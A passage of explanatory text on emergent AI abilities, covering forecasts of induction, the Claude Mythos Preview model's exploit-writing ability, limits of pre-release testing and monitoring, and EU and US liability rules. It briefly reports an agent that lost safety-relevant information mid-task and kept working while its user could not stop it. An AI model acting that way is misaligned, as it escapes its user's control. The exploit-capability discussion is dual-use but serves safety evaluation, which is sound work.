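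A more ambitious approach is to look for the parts of an ability inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used this approach to forecast *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, a model with this ability will predict "Dalloway". To do this, the model first needs a component that records, for each word, the word before it. It can then find a word that followed "Mrs" earlier in the text and repeat it.

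Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and recorded when this component formed in each. The order in which it formed closely matched the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of training. The best rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning, too little to be much use as a forecast.

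Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where knowing the previous word was useful in itself, the component also formed in models that could not acquire induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten of those runs. A stricter rule, based on more of the mechanism, gave no false alarms and ranked the successful runs perfectly. Howe recorded each prediction before the relevant data existed, so the predictions could not have been adjusted afterwards. But the result applies to small models and to a named ability whose workings researchers already understand.

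With all these methods, someone must name an ability or choose a test before predicting anything about it. Better predictions of when an ability will appear and how strong it will be therefore do little to show which abilities will appear. A combination of skills that nobody has imagined has neither a benchmark nor a known precursor.

### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and attributed the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

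Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox that the browser's makers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits and partial success in 29 more attempts.

"Not explicitly trained" suggests that Anthropic did not set out to teach the model to write exploits. It does not rule out examples of exploits in the training data, which probably included many because it contained a great deal of code and technical writing. The model may therefore have had plenty of relevant material to combine.

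The kind of ability was not a surprise either. Anthropic was looking for progress in this area, and regularly tested its models on about a thousand open-source projects, grading the worst fault they could cause. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That statement was accurate about Opus 4.6 but soon out of date, and because it did not forecast what the next model could do, it does not show that Anthropic predicted wrongly.

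Outside assessments differ in emphasis. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had tracked such abilities since 2023, found that Mythos was a step up from earlier models at a time when these abilities were already improving fast. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI cautioned that the large number of reported flaws did not prove a leap in the ability to find them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on the search, and Anthropic's programme for defenders included up to $100 million in credits. This objection applies less to the Firefox experiment, because both models worked from flaws that Opus had already found.

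In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. This may help explain the jump, since a model that becomes reliable at each stage can suddenly succeed at the whole attack, much as better accuracy on single digits produces a jump in complete, correct answers.

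The case also shows why it matters to say whom a behaviour is useful to. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing software and attacking it. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important systems. An engineer who repairs a flaw and a criminal who exploits it may want almost the same work from the model, so it would be difficult to remove the unwanted ability without harming the useful one.

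### Looking for what nobody specified

Designers use several kinds of check, and each can miss something different:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tasks at intervals during training | When a particular ability appears | Abilities for which nobody wrote a task |
| Statistics on behaviour during training | A new habit, such as locking boxes | Behaviour that nobody counts, or that is too rare to affect an average |
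| Tests before release | Performance under chosen conditions | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that depends on other tools or later experience |
| Monitoring in use | Behaviour in response to real requests | Harm that is complete before anyone notices or can intervene |

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Carlini and colleagues found a serious 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD after running the model Mythos Preview on it about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand succeeds, a tester who stops after 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success and concluding that the model cannot find the flaw.

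A system can pass many tests and still cause incidents in use. After 300 tests without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a product that people use 10,000 times a day, that rate would mean about 100 incidents a day.

Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress, as Anthropic's existing security benchmarks largely did for Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues instead had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorised. Professional reviewers then checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. This kind of testing measures what a model can do outside a benchmark, but it is slow and needs experts, and it still began with an instruction to look for security flaws.

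If an agent saves skills, its developers may test it with an empty skill library or one they chose, but after six months each customer's copy has its own library and may behave in ways the original tests did not cover. The developers could repeat the tests on copies of those libraries if customers agreed to share them.

Monitoring should catch some of what the tests missed, but it helps only if someone can act on what it finds. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* describes an agent that lost safety-relevant information during a long task and kept working. Its user could not stop it remotely.

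### Foreseeability and control in the courts

Under US negligence law, a person is generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but the exact sequence of events need not be foreseeable. Suppose someone trips over a tray that the delivery robot has wedged under a door. A court could ask whether the makers should have foreseen that a robot carrying trays might leave one on the floor, without asking whether they foresaw that it would wedge one under a door.

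Calo, whose 2015 article defined emergence as unpredictably useful behaviour, expected that useful systems would sometimes cause harm that legitimately surprised everyone involved, particularly when several systems interacted. Foreseeability plays some part even in *strict liability*, which does not require proof of fault, so he thought courts might need another basis for deciding who pays for such harm.

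Rules that depend on exclusive control also suit these systems poorly. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, a court may infer that the warehouse was negligent, because barrels rarely fall without negligence and nobody else controlled this one. One company may have built the delivery robot's body and another trained its language model. The building's managers set its tasks and the staff's requests shaped what it saved, so none of them had exclusive control of what it learned.

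Jack Balkin, another US legal scholar, replied to Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He accepted that emergent behaviour makes responsibility harder to assign, and added that many people may have contributed to the software. But he objected to looking for the essential features of robots and building the law around them. In his view, the legal problems depend on how people use a technology and on which parts of social life it brings into dispute. He was especially interested in how people treat robots as substitutes for human beings for some purposes and not others.

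Balkin's approach explains why the law might treat a wedged door differently in an ordinary corridor and in a hospital ward. But it doesn't answer Calo's question about people hurt by behaviour that no reasonable person could have foreseen. The law has to leave the loss with the injured person or move it to somebody else.

### Who pays under the new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) moves much of that loss to manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026; it was originally 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

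Software counts as a product, apart from free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release.

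The directive's recitals are introductory statements that explain its purpose. In the text published by the Council of the EU, recital 32 states more directly that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

Two defences matter for products that learn:

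- *The defect came later.* A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.
- *Nobody could have discovered it.* A manufacturer can also escape by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time during which the product remained under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence, within limits.

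The second defence makes foreseeability relevant again, but its effect depends on what counts as the defect. If the defect is the particular trick that the robot learned, perhaps nobody could have discovered it in advance. If the defect is a design that lets the robot adopt new tricks without checking them for danger, the manufacturer knew about it from the start. Recital 32 favours the second reading, but a recital helps courts interpret a rule and does not replace it. The test concerns the general state of knowledge, so a manufacturer could not use the defence merely because it was unaware of a published method that would have revealed the problem.

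Continued learning can also extend the period for claims, which normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market. A substantial modification starts a new period, and Recital 40 applies this to modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning. If a robot goes on sale in 2027 and its learning substantially modifies it in 2032, someone it injures in 2040 because of that modification could still have a claim.

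Injured people may find it hard to prove how a neural network caused an accident. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that it exists unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not for damage to property used only for work. A tenant who trips over the tray could have a claim, while a company whose stock the robot ruined would have to rely on other law. The EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Chambers, *The EU's approach to AI liability*).

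### Rules that ask for a forecast

Safety regulators ask manufacturers to describe changes before they happen. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. If the system will keep learning, the provider can specify in that assessment how it and its performance may change. Changes within those terms do not require a new assessment. An unplanned change requires one if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

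The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar method for medical devices, which it calls a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and it has three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For a hearing aid that learns how much to amplify different sounds for its wearer, the plan could set the range of permitted adjustments and the tests each must pass, without predicting anyone's final setting. If the hearing aid also learned to detect falls from its motion sensor, that might be very useful, but it would be a new purpose outside the plan.

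The rules therefore ask for different kinds of foresight:

| Rule | What the maker must predict | What happens if it did not predict the change |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | The general kind of harm, as far as a reasonable person could | The injured person may bear the loss if the harm was unforeseeable |
| EU product liability | No particular behaviour, but ignorance excuses the maker only if nobody could have discovered the defect | The maker usually pays if a defect caused the damage |
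| EU AI Act | How a high-risk system may change as it learns | A new assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose |
| FDA change control plan | Specific modifications and how to test them | The change may need a new application |

Planning rules work best when designers can set limits on a change without knowing its details, as with the hearing aid. They work much less well when a system combines skills in a way nobody has thought of, because the manufacturer may not notice in time to ask for a new assessment. Liability applies whether or not the manufacturer notices, but only after someone has been hurt. It could also discourage useful learning, since a manufacturer has to pay for the harm unexpected behaviour causes but may not be able to charge customers for the benefits.

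Designers can reduce the risk by freezing the weights before sale, but a product that still saves notes or skills may still fall under the rules on learning. Xu and colleagues deny that a frozen model with saved notes has learned anything, but the EU directive also refers to acquiring new features. A court could reasonably decide that a robot has acquired a new feature if it can write itself a procedure for propping doors open.
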